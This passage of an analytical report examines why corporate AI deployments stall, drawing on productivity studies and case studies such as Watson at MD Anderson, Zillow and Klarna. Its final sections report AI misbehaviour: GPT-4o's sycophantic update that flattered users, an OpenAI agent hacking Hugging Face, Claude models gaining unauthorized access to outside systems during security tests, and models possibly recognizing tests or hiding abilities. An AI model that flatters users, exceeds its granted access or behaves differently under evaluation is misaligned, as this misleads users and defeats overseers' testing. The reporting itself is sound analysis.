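| Instrumental variable | Plants whose managers did or did not name lack of AI expertise as a barrier | About −44% |

The third method compares plants by whether their managers named expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and produced about 6% less per worker (0.064 on a logarithmic scale). If AI expertise affects productivity only by leading a plant to use more AI, then AI caused the whole gap. Dividing 0.064 by 0.083 gives about 0.77, which means that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use would lower output per worker by 54%. Allowing for equipment brings the figure down to 44%.

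Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by twelve. Managers who have thought about AI enough to notice that they lack expertise may be better managers. If that explained one point of the six-point gap, it would account for 12 of the 77 points. McElheran and colleagues tested for such problems in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant, two groups where the manager's answer did not predict AI use. If the answer is related to productivity only through AI use, neither group should have a productivity gap, and they found no significant gap in either. But the margins of error are wide enough to include the original 6% gap, so the check is weak.

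The 44% also applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitized, so they probably had poorer data for the AI to learn from. The other two methods are a better guide for a typical plant, and they give a loss of 1–2%.

McElheran and colleagues have softened their claims since the first version. In April 2025, they announced "causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns", and MIT Sloan reported their selection-corrected estimate of the loss as about 60 percentage points. By July, they wrote of "J-curve-shaped effects". In the December abstract, they describe initial losses "preceding medium-term gains". In the text, they say that the instrumental-variable method is not meant to give definitive causal estimates, although they still conclude that AI adoption "robustly causes" short-run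 losses. They presented the softer abstract again at a conference in July 2026.

### Signs of costly adjustment

In the J-curve model, a dip can appear in the statistics without any real loss, as it did for the insurer. McElheran and colleagues argue that the plants' losses were real because production changed. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher built up about $2.9 million more in unfinished goods. Plants that used more AI also had more industrial robots and fewer workers.

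All three changes are consistent with a plant rearranging its work. A manager who doesn't yet trust a new scheduling system will keep extra half-finished parts in case it fails, and speeding up one stage may require robots at the next. But the estimates come from the same instrumental variable as the 44% estimate, so they have the same weaknesses.

### Young firms and old firms

The loss depended heavily on a firm's age. The estimates for the 55,000 firms imply the following effects of one standard deviation more AI use:

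| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

In the first period, firms break even at an age of about 13 years. Only the 25-year-old firm, which is close to the average age, shows a fall in productivity followed by a rise, and the rise recovers about a sixth of the loss. The young firm gains throughout, while the oldest loses and doesn't recover. The J-curve in the average therefore comes partly from mixing firms that did well with firms that did badly. These figures are rough because the two columns use different measures of productivity and the estimates have wide margins of error.

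The second column also covers only firms that were still in the data in 2021. If five of ten firms using AI grow by 2% and the other five shrink until they close, a researcher who looks only at the survivors will see growth of 2%. McElheran and colleagues accept that their longer-term results probably look too good for reasons like this.

The most likely reason for the age gap is that older plants had more to lose. Plants at least 25 years old that used more AI gave up some of their structured management practices. Ordinary employees reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. Such practices collect what workers know. In one car factory, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to change how everybody at that station worked. If a monitoring system takes over spotting problems, the factory may stop using the whiteboards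 and lose knowledge that the system never had. Nelson and Winter's view that routines hold a firm's memory predicts this kind of loss.

McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to the abandoned practices, because losing them would lower productivity by 32% and the total loss was 68%. But percentage losses don't add up this way, since a plant that loses 32% twice has lost 54%, not 64%. On a logarithmic scale, where losses do add up, the practices account for about 0.40 of 1.13, or a little over a third. That is close to the one-third in the April version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. The value of good management used in the calculation also comes partly from an experiment in Indian factories.

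Firms that were trying to enter new markets or launch new products also lost less than others. Plants that did not use AI themselves were about 40% more productive if other plants in the same firm used it, though this is another instrumental-variable estimate. The difference suggests that plants in the same firm share lessons or data.

The sizes of these losses are a poor guide to the effects of language models, which are cheaper and easier to try out, but the mechanism is more likely to apply to them. An insurer that lets a model answer claims letters may stop holding the weekly meeting where handlers compared odd cases, and only later learn what purpose it served. An old insurer has more such meetings than a new one. Firms that use AI for little beyond drafting emails have made no such change, which may be why most executives surveyed at the end of 2025 reported no effect on productivity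 rather than a loss.

### Whether readiness belongs to the firm

The Census studies treat AI readiness as something a plant has or lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) asked whether readiness is instead a property of the firm's technical field. They followed more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022, so their data also largely predate the use of language models in business. They scored each company's AI capability from mentions of AI in its annual report, its AI-related assets and the share of its job advertisements that asked for AI skills.

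A field's readiness score is based on how often its patents also carry an AI classification. Each year, the fields are ranked and scored from 0.1 for the bottom tenth to 1 for the top tenth. A company's readiness is the average score across its patents, so a company with one patent in a field scored 0.8, six in a field scored 0.5 and three in a field scored 0.6 has a readiness of 0.56.

In a field with a readiness of zero, one more point of AI capability was associated with about 3% lower revenue per employee the next year. In a field with a readiness of one, that loss almost vanished (−0.0297 + 0.0272 = −0.0025), but total productivity was still about 1.4% lower. These main estimates don't support Zeng and colleagues' description of the overall effect in ready fields as positive. Readiness seems to have determined how much companies lost from AI, and few can have gained much in the following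 year. Companies in ready fields did register more new product trademarks as their AI capability rose, so some of the benefit may have come later.

Zeng and colleagues then separated two reasons why a company's readiness might change. The fields it patents in might develop, or the company might move between fields, so they held each fixed in turn. Only the development of the fields made a detectable difference to what companies got from AI. Much of that development seems to have come from academic research, since patents from research institutions in a field predicted patents from companies there over the next two years. In drug discovery, one of their examples, early AI projects struggled because biomedical data were scattered or inaccessible, which no single drug company could fix.

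On this evidence, readiness depends mostly on the state of the technology in a company's field. That partly supports the technology-deficit account, because a well-run company can fail if AI does not yet suit its kind of work. But the field may lack shared data or technical standards, which a better general model would not supply. Zeng and colleagues advise companies in unready fields to practice "strategic waiting". This could hurt these companies if Cohen and Levinthal are right that firms that stop learning about a technology may fail to notice when it becomes useful.

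The readiness measure relies on patents, which show where inventors are trying to use AI, not where it works. Because Zeng and colleagues rank fields against each other, an improvement in AI that helped every field equally would leave the scores unchanged, so the study can explain differences between fields but not progress over time. Their list of AI assets includes ordinary computers, servers and websites, so part of the 3% loss may come from general IT spending. They also note that a company's readiness changes little from year to year. That makes any benefit from changing fields hard to detect, and their margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

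### How long a dip can last

A dip followed by a recovery supports the J-curve. But a dip that never ends can also seem to support it, because the recovery can always be said to be still to come. For a whole economy, no length of wait would refute the theory, because its formula implies that official figures understate productivity for as long as investment in the technology grows faster than the capital stock. Software investment had done so, with interruptions, since the 1990s.

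Claims of a recovery are hard to check. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a claim that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase". Productivity can jump for many reasons. In the J-curve formula, measured growth exceeds true growth only after investment growth has fallen below the growth of the capital stock, so a claim of a harvest in this sense should come with evidence that investment has slowed.

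The theory can be refuted for a single firm because an investment has to pay for itself before it wears out. Suppose a redesigned process lasts L years before a newer system replaces it, and the firm loses d a year during the dip and gains g a year afterward. Ignoring interest, the firm breaks even only if the dip lasts no longer than L × g/(d + g) years. If the process lasts six years and the annual gain equals the annual loss, the dip can last at most three years. If the annual gain is twice the annual loss, it can last four.

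Generative AI is changing so fast that six years is a generous lifetime for a process built around it. Firms that rebuilt a process in 2024 should therefore be back at their starting level, relative to similar firms that did not, by about 2028. If most are still below it then, the J-curve is the wrong explanation for their losses. Anyone who wants to allow more time should say in advance how large the eventual gain will be. A firm that bought subscriptions and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment, so the J-curve gives no reason to expect it to recover.

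The factory systems may last longer, perhaps 15 years, so a firm could break even after a dip of seven or eight years if the later gain equals the loss. The average firm in the Census data recovered about a sixth of its loss in four years. At that pace it would need about 25 years to recover fully, so the recovery would have to speed up considerably for the investment to pay off.

Even if firms recovered when expected, the cause could have been better technology rather than organizational learning. Comparing firms by the year they adopted AI, as Chatterji and colleagues did with ChatGPT use, would help separate the two causes. McElheran and colleagues could not make this comparison because their data do not show the exact year each firm began using AI.

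## Case reports of stalled and reversed deployments

Case reports contain details that surveys and productivity statistics leave out, such as which system a firm used, when it stopped and what people there thought had gone wrong. Four questions help to sort them: what the system got wrong, what the firm did, whether a better model would have succeeded in the same firm, and whether another firm would have succeeded with the same model. The first two can be answered from documents. The other two require judgment, though similar events elsewhere sometimes help.

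### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

In October 2013, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it was building the Oncology Expert Advisor with IBM's Watson, the system that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The tool was meant to help cancer doctors by summarizing a patient's history, suggesting treatments and clinical trials, and advising on managing care. It predates today's language models. Its developers used the records of past patients and established the correct answers for about 1,000 of them.

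The University of Texas System, which runs MD Anderson, published an audit of the hospital's IBM Watson project on 31 January 2017, according to Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships*. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reports that the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and $23 million to the consultancy PwC by the end of August 2016. Doctors were not using the system on patients, and no other hospital had piloted it. IBM stopped supporting it on 1 September 2016, and the agreement then in force prohibited its use in treatment except for testing.

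The auditors examined how the hospital had bought the system and gave no opinion on its abilities, as IBM pointed out in its reply. IBM also cited their figure of 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, a paper from the project, has more detailed results. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the system finds):

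F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The system scored 90–96% on facts such as the diagnosis, but only 63–65% on facts that depend on time, such as the order of a patient's treatments. A doctor choosing the next drug needs to know which drugs the patient has already had. If precision and recall were both 64%, more than a third of the entries in a treatment history would be wrong, and more than a third of the true ones would be missing.

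The treatment suggestions scored much higher, with 99.9% recall and 88% precision, but the system based them on the patient profile it had built itself. If the researchers judged the suggestions against that profile, a drug that had already failed could count as correct whenever the profile left it out.

The hospital also made the job harder. The project began with one bone marrow disease, then added five types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later, according to CIO. In 2016 the hospital replaced its medical records system with Epic's, and nobody updated the adviser to read the new records. Doctors who had tried the adviser in 2015 were impressed by how quickly it assembled a patient's history, so the switch may have ended a project that some of its users liked.

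The business case was demanding too. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a contract term requiring the hospital to pay IBM about a third of the value the finished system produced, with a minimum of $450,000 a month. To recover $62.1 million from the remaining two-thirds within five years, the hospital would have needed about $1.55 million of value a month, and more to cover its own staff's time, which the $62.1 million excludes.

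A better model would probably have helped at MD Anderson. Current language models can read notes in formats that nobody prepared for them, so a change of records system would be less likely to stop them from working. A more accurate treatment history would also have removed the most serious known fault. The hospital would still have had to test the system on patients and get doctors to use it.

No other hospital tried the same system, so it is unknown whether one could have succeeded with it. Other hospitals used a separate IBM product, Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments using national guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found 26 studies of it in five countries. Agreement between Watson for Oncology and the hospitals'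 own teams of specialists ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. It was generally lower for advanced cancers, for older patients and where hospitals had trouble getting the recommended treatments, so some of the variation came from the patients and the available drugs. Low agreement doesn't prove the system was wrong, but a hospital has little use for a system if its specialists reject most of the suggestions.

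The MD Anderson project fits the technology-deficit account best. The hospital managed it poorly, but after three years the system still could not reliably do a central part of its job.

### Zillow's home-buying program

The American property website Zillow used algorithms to estimate home values, and from 2018 it bought homes, made light repairs and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It wrote down its housing inventory by $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. On 2 November 2021 Zillow told shareholders that it was closing the program and cutting about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

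A company that buys homes at prices set by an algorithm can lose money even if the algorithm is right on average, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 homes worth $300,000 each, and half the offers are 10% too high and half 10% too low. If 40 owners accept the high offers and 10 accept the low ones, Zillow overpays by an average of $18,000 per home it buys. If a better model cut the errors to 3% and the same owners accepted, the average overpayment would fall to $5,400.

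But it would help less with the other part of the risk, which is that prices fall before Zillow can resell. If they fall 5%, Zillow loses another $15,000 per home, even if it knew exactly what each home was worth on the day it bought it. Zillow had increased this risk by buying three times as many homes as it could sell. According to the Wall Street Journal, managers had raised offers above the algorithm's estimates that year to buy more homes, so some of the overpayment was their decision.

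Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, continued in a similar business. It bought even more homes in the same quarter and made a gross profit. A year later, after interest rates had risen, it wrote down its inventory of homes by $573 million. Opendoor may have priced homes better in 2021, or been more careful about renovation and resale, but its methods did not protect it when the market turned.

Neither organizational learning nor a deficit in the technology explains this case well. The business had thin margins, had borrowed against a large stock of homes, and depended on forecasting prices months ahead more precisely than anyone has shown to be possible. The algorithm's forecasts were too weak for the plan, but a sensible plan would have assumed weak forecasts.

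### General Motors' seat bracket

In McClure and Gerdau's bracket case, the software did what its users asked. In 2018, GM and the software company Autodesk presented the lighter bracket as a single piece that could replace eight welded components, but GM's suppliers could not stamp it from sheet steel. McClure and Gerdau conclude that the technology worked but the organization was not ready.

That conclusion assumes GM should have rebuilt its supply chain. Suppose the new bracket saves 0.4 kilograms, GM values each kilogram saved at $10, and 3D printing the bracket costs $30 more than stamping the old one. GM would then lose $26 on every bracket, or $13 million a year on half a million cars. An organization that refuses this change has learned its costs correctly. If printing cost only $2 more, GM would gain $2 a bracket, and McClure and Gerdau would have a stronger case.

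A better design tool would have made little difference unless someone had specified that the part had to be stamped, and a stampable bracket would probably have been heavier. Another firm might well have used the original design. Aircraft makers print some of their brackets because they make fewer of them and save much more money for each kilogram they remove. If printing was too expensive in 2018, the case fits neither the organizational learning account nor the technology deficit account, since the tool was capable and the firm may have been right to reject the design.

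### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These made up two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, equaled the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

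In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

The equal satisfaction scores may have hidden the drop in quality. If human agents satisfied 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones, and two-thirds of the questions were easy, their average would be 80%. An assistant that took only the easy questions and satisfied 80% of those customers would match that average, even though human agents had satisfied 90% of customers with the same kind of question. Klarna would see the difference only by comparing human agents and the assistant on the same kind of question.

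Klarna kept its AI assistant, although press accounts often treat it as a firm that gave up on AI. In November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 employees, so the deployment did not stall by the definition used here. A better model would have satisfied more customers, though some want a person however good the answer is. Another firm with the same model could have avoided the problem by tracking quality separately for easy and hard questions. Klarna's change fits the organizational-learning account, and it comes close to double-loop learning because the company revised its measure of success as well as its staffing.

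Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse its decision much sooner. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer telephone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank apologized and withdrew the cuts, saying its first assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business.

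The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week gave little support for 45 redundancies. Divided among 45 people, that is about nine calls each per working day. At 40 calls a day each, ten employees could handle the 2,000 in a five-day week, unless the calls were long or the staff did a lot of other work.

A bot that could handle several times as many calls might have made the job cuts workable, but the bank would still have announced them without knowing how many people it needed. With the same bot, it could have waited a few months, counted the calls and let staff leave gradually. The case fits the organizational-learning account, though the bank's error was more in planning than in failing to absorb the technology.

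### A healthcare system with too many ideas

The companies in these cases each had one large idea. Wiesenfeld, of New York University, and Kellogg, of MIT, studied the opposite situation in *Generative organizational learning*, a case study of a healthcare system that adopted generative AI early. They asked how employees there searched for ideas, created solutions, shared what they knew and discarded what didn't work. *Strategic Organization* published the study online in December 2025 and in print in May 2026.

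*Why Most Organizations Aren't Getting Value from Generative AI* (NYU Stern, 2026) reports that people well beyond the usual experts at the healthcare system could now propose and build solutions, and that they produced many that could work across the organization. The difficulty moved from finding ideas to deciding which to adopt, adapt or discard. Theories of organizational learning, by contrast, generally assume that useful knowledge is scarce. Cohen and Levinthal, for example, were concerned with firms that miss valuable outside ideas.

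The organization learned to handle the surplus by holding office hours, where anyone could get help, and "promptathons", where staff wrote and tested instructions for a model. It also used a second language model to filter out inaccurate or unsafe ideas.

If staff propose 400 solutions, 40 of them unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the others, it passes 324 safe solutions and four unsafe ones. Someone still has to find the four unsafe ones, choose among the rest and connect the best to the hospital's software. If nobody has time for this work, the benefits can easily be limited to the employees who thought of the ideas.

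Wiesenfeld and Kellogg's use of "forgetting" includes deliberately discarding solutions that don't work. By contrast, older American factories that used more AI let useful management practices lapse. A hospital that never discarded anything would accumulate outdated instructions, especially since each new model can make an earlier solution unnecessary. But discarding solutions could also eliminate an idea that the current model is too weak to carry out and its successor could handle easily.

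Wiesenfeld and Kellogg conclude that generative AI benefits organizations only when they redesign how people learn, innovate and judge ideas. Their single case cannot show that this redesign is necessary, because they do not compare the hospital with a similar one that lacked these arrangements. The study is better evidence of where the difficulty lies once staff have capable tools. The Procter & Gamble experiment found something similar on a smaller scale, since AI helped people produce good ideas more than it helped them pick the best.

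*The First Generative AI Prompt-A-Thon in Healthcare*, which Wiesenfeld co-wrote, describes a related program at NYU Langone Health in New York, which opened a private service running models such as GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. That date gives some idea of how old the technology was. A judge based on a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but staff with newer models would also produce more proposals for it to judge.

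### A medical center and a law firm

With Karunakaran of Stanford, Wiesenfeld and Kellogg then compared an academic medical center they call NE Health with a corporate law firm they call LegalCo. Over two years, both gave employees a secure place to experiment with generative AI, trained them and encouraged them to build tools for the whole organization. NE Health now has 141 such tools in use and LegalCo has three, according to MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026).

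At LegalCo, more than 80% of the experts who took part eventually stopped. They didn't object to AI, but few got any credit for the extra work they had taken on, which included testing what the models could reliably do, reviewing results with colleagues and adapting tools each time the models changed. Kellogg describes the problem as one of persistence, because people must choose to go on week after week. The losses can be so gradual that a manager would hardly notice them in any single month. If 1.5% of the remaining participants drop out each week, 79% will have gone after two years.

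NE Health supported the same work in four ways:

- It kept teaching people after the initial training and assigned technical experts to its most important projects.
- Staff used a shared set of criteria to judge tools and had forums for comparing results.
- Leaders screened tools for risk and helped connect them to existing software.
- AI work counted in job descriptions, performance reviews and promotions.

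In *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them*, Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg found no meaningful differences between NE Health and LegalCo in AI readiness, access to technology, regulation or how well AI suited the problems. The last of these is hard to accept without more detail. NE Health's experts worked on patient-friendly discharge summaries, where a model rewrites a record it has been given and a nurse can check the result against that record. LegalCo's experts worked on legal research, where a model has to find the right cases among thousands, and a lawyer who relies on an invented case or misses a relevant one may harm a client. The model could therefore have been much less useful at LegalCo even though both organizations had equally good access to it.

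In an earlier study of corporate AI projects, described in Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Karunakaran saw a project for managers who each ran a different property, with its own customers and staff. Their work differed so much that a single tool for all of them was nearly impossible.

The two organizations also differ in ways that make NE Health's methods hard to copy. An academic medical center rewards publishing, so its staff could advance their careers by writing papers about their experiments. Lawyers at a corporate firm usually advance by billing clients, and they can't bill the hours they spend testing a model. The number of tools is also only a rough measure of success, because a large hospital has more departments that can use them, and 141 tools in use could still produce no measurable return.

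A more reliable model would have reduced the testing and reviewing that drove LegalCo's experts away, so the technology was part of the burden. But frequent new models also require more adaptation, which a firm has to support somehow. The case mostly fits the organizational-learning account, but the difference in tasks means the technology may also be a cause, and two organizations are too few to rule that out.

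### Sorting the cases

| Case | Would a better model have succeeded in the same firm? | Would another firm have succeeded with the same model? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson at MD Anderson, 2013–2016 | Probably, if the hospital had limited the scope | Unlikely | Technology deficit |
| Zillow, 2021 | It would have lost less, but a falling market could still have sunk it | Opendoor did for a year | Neither: a business plan that needed impossible forecasts |
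| GM's bracket, 2018 | No | Yes, where saving weight is worth more | Probably neither: production cost |
| Klarna, 2024–2025 | Partly | Yes, if it had tracked quality by type of question | Organizational learning, though the deployment did not stall |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Only if the bot took far more calls | Yes, if it had counted calls before cutting jobs | Organizational learning |
| LegalCo, reported in 2026 | Partly | A medical center did, on different work | Mostly organizational learning |

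The six well-known cases in this table are not a representative sample, so they can't show what percentage of deployments stall for each reason. The grouping also depends on judgment, since someone who thinks GM should have paid for new production methods would move the bracket into the organizational-learning group.

### How cases become public

These failures became public for reasons that had little to do with how typical they were. MD Anderson is a state institution, so its auditors published their findings, whereas a private hospital could have closed the same project quietly. Zillow had to explain a large loss to its shareholders. The union made Commonwealth Bank's mistake public by taking it to a tribunal. A firm that spends $40,000 on a drafting tool and lets the subscription lapse faces none of these pressures to disclose the failure.

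Selective reporting can distort the apparent causes of failures as well as their number. Suppose 700 of 1,000 stalls result from how firms are run and 300 from weak technology. If reporters hear of 1% of the organizational stalls and 5% of the technical ones, because an AI that makes absurd mistakes is a better story, they will publish seven organizational cases and 15 technical ones. Readers would conclude that technology causes about two-thirds of stalls, when it causes 30%. If the reporting rates were reversed, readers would see 35 organizational stalls and three technical ones.

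The companies' explanations may all be true, but each also emphasized what suited the company. IBM pointed to the auditors' focus on purchasing, which drew attention away from what Watson could do. Barton blamed unpredictable home prices, which was easier than admitting to raising offers above the algorithm's estimates. By blaming its own assessment, Commonwealth Bank could end the dispute without discussing how well the bot worked. Klarna was preparing to go public in 2025, when it helped to talk about both its savings from AI and its concern for customers.

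The researchers who studied NE Health and LegalCo had less to protect, and because they used pseudonyms for the organizations, employees could speak more freely. The pseudonyms also prevent outsiders from checking the story against the law firm's records or asking which models it used.

A second attempt at the same job with a newer model would provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of the first. In 2017, MD Anderson said it was seeking competitive bids to find out how far the industry had progressed, according to Engadget's *Watson cancer research runs into trouble* (2017). To compare the two systems, the hospital would have had to give the new supplier the same patients' records and ask it to reconstruct the same treatment histories.

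## What an AI developer learns about its model and what a firm learns

If MD Anderson had given a new supplier the same patients' records, the hospital would have learned whether a better system could do its work, while the supplier would have learned how its model handles medical histories. The two kinds of learning also come from different feedback and change different things.

| | The developer | The adopting firm |
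|---|---|---|
| What it learns about | The model's behavior, across everyone's uses | Its own work, and where the model helps with it |
| Feedback | Evaluations, trials with small groups of users, usage data | Costs, errors, complaints, lost or gained customers |
| What it changes | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its standing instructions, the rules for releasing it | Roles, routines, checks, measures of success |
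| Who benefits | Every user of the model | That firm, and sometimes only one department |

Suppose a model often misreads dates, and each of the 5,000 firms using it spends 40 hours setting up a check, for a total of 200,000 hours. The developer might fix the fault in 2,000 hours, and the fix would also help firms that had never noticed it. But the developer could not supply the unwritten refund exceptions that made the support bot fail, because they differ from firm to firm and appear in none of the developer's tests. Developer learning can therefore raise success rates for all customers at once, but it does little to explain why one customer succeeds and another fails with the same model.

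The developer also measures more than the firm does. *From Automation to Augmentation*, a 2026 literature review, found that most of the firms studied achieve at best single-loop learning with AI, correcting its errors without redesigning how people work with it. But the review found no study that measures such learning for a firm as a whole, so its finding about most firms is hard to check.

### When the model changes

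A new version of a model can make a firm's knowledge of the old one obsolete. Suppose an insurer's staff have learned that its drafting tool gets dates wrong, so they check every date and nothing else. If the developer then releases a version that makes half as many errors, checking only the dates may miss the errors that remain.

| Errors per 1,000 letters | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
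| Wrong dates | 40 | 5 |
| Misquoted policy clauses | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 25 |
| Errors that reach customers | 10 | 20 |

The model has improved, but twice as many errors reach customers until the staff change what they check. The insurer could protect itself by keeping a few hundred old cases with known answers and testing each new version on them before using it. This is much like the testing a developer does, but it covers only the insurer's own work.

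Pedota conducted 40 interviews at eight Italian firms that each had fewer than 250 employees and both used and sold AI. The firms had to monitor and retrain their models as conditions changed, and people who knew the business had to work closely with people who knew the AI. A technology chief at one firm warned that the risk comes when a company begins to trust an algorithm, because the algorithm may respond wrongly to a later change in the company's processes. A firm that rents a model has the same problem, but the vendor decides when the model changes.

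### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

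Two changes can each look harmless in separate tests but favor flattery when combined. As an invented example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on pleasing the user, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change shifts 20% of the total weight to pleasing the user, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If two such changes bring that weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

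OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy. Its evaluations covered subjects such as math, coding and general chat, its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. But a test that counts approval was unlikely to catch this fault, because approval was one of the signals that had probably caused it. Some expert testers did say that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and decided to launch.

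Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI made its first correction by changing the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was single-loop learning, since OpenAI corrected the model's behavior but not the process that had approved the update. It was also very effective, because customers got the old model back as easily as they had received the faulty update, without having to understand the fault or even know about it.

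OpenAI then said that problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was experts' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise to announce updates matters most to firms. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small. A manager who used ChatGPT to criticize draft letters that weekend, unaware of the update, might have concluded that the drafts had improved.

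Argyris and Schön count a change in the norms that define good performance as double-loop learning, so the new launch criteria qualify and the rollback does not. OpenAI had been treating users' approval as enough to overrule its experts, and it gave up that standard. Its goal for the model stayed the same, however. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

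The evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement of its intentions. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed a release, citing a safety review, which suggests that it did become more willing to hold back a model. The same issue reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, which no launch rule could have caught. OpenAI said that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

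### What a developer can miss

A developer sees far more of a model's behavior than any customer does, which helps most with rare faults. If a fault never appears in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. An insurer that has checked 3,000 letters without finding a serious error can therefore be confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A developer that has checked 3 million conversations without finding one can put the limit at about one in a million. With 500 million conversations a week, there could still be about 500 serious errors every week.

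The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's models might recognize tests more often or have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that they might behave badly only in particular circumstances that are hard to find. Anthropic nevertheless argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behavior or aims that the developer did not intend, was low. It argued this partly from its experience with earlier models, but a developer's knowledge of old versions can go out of date, as a customer's can.

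Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their light review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and included no new tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

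A developer can also overlook evidence it already has. After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search had skipped a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across those records in August, about seven months after the incident, while preparing material for METR, an outside organization. The company then scanned about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

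An insurer can't tell from a developer's research on misalignment whether a model will handle its claims correctly. Even if the developer had completely ruled out misalignment, the model could still misquote policies, so the insurer has to collect evidence about its own letters itself. That evidence wouldn't rule out dangerous faults, because a model that has them could still write excellent letters.

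### When the developer is also the adopter

An AI company can change both the model and the work. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was unsure of that figure.

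The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure, a combined index of benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

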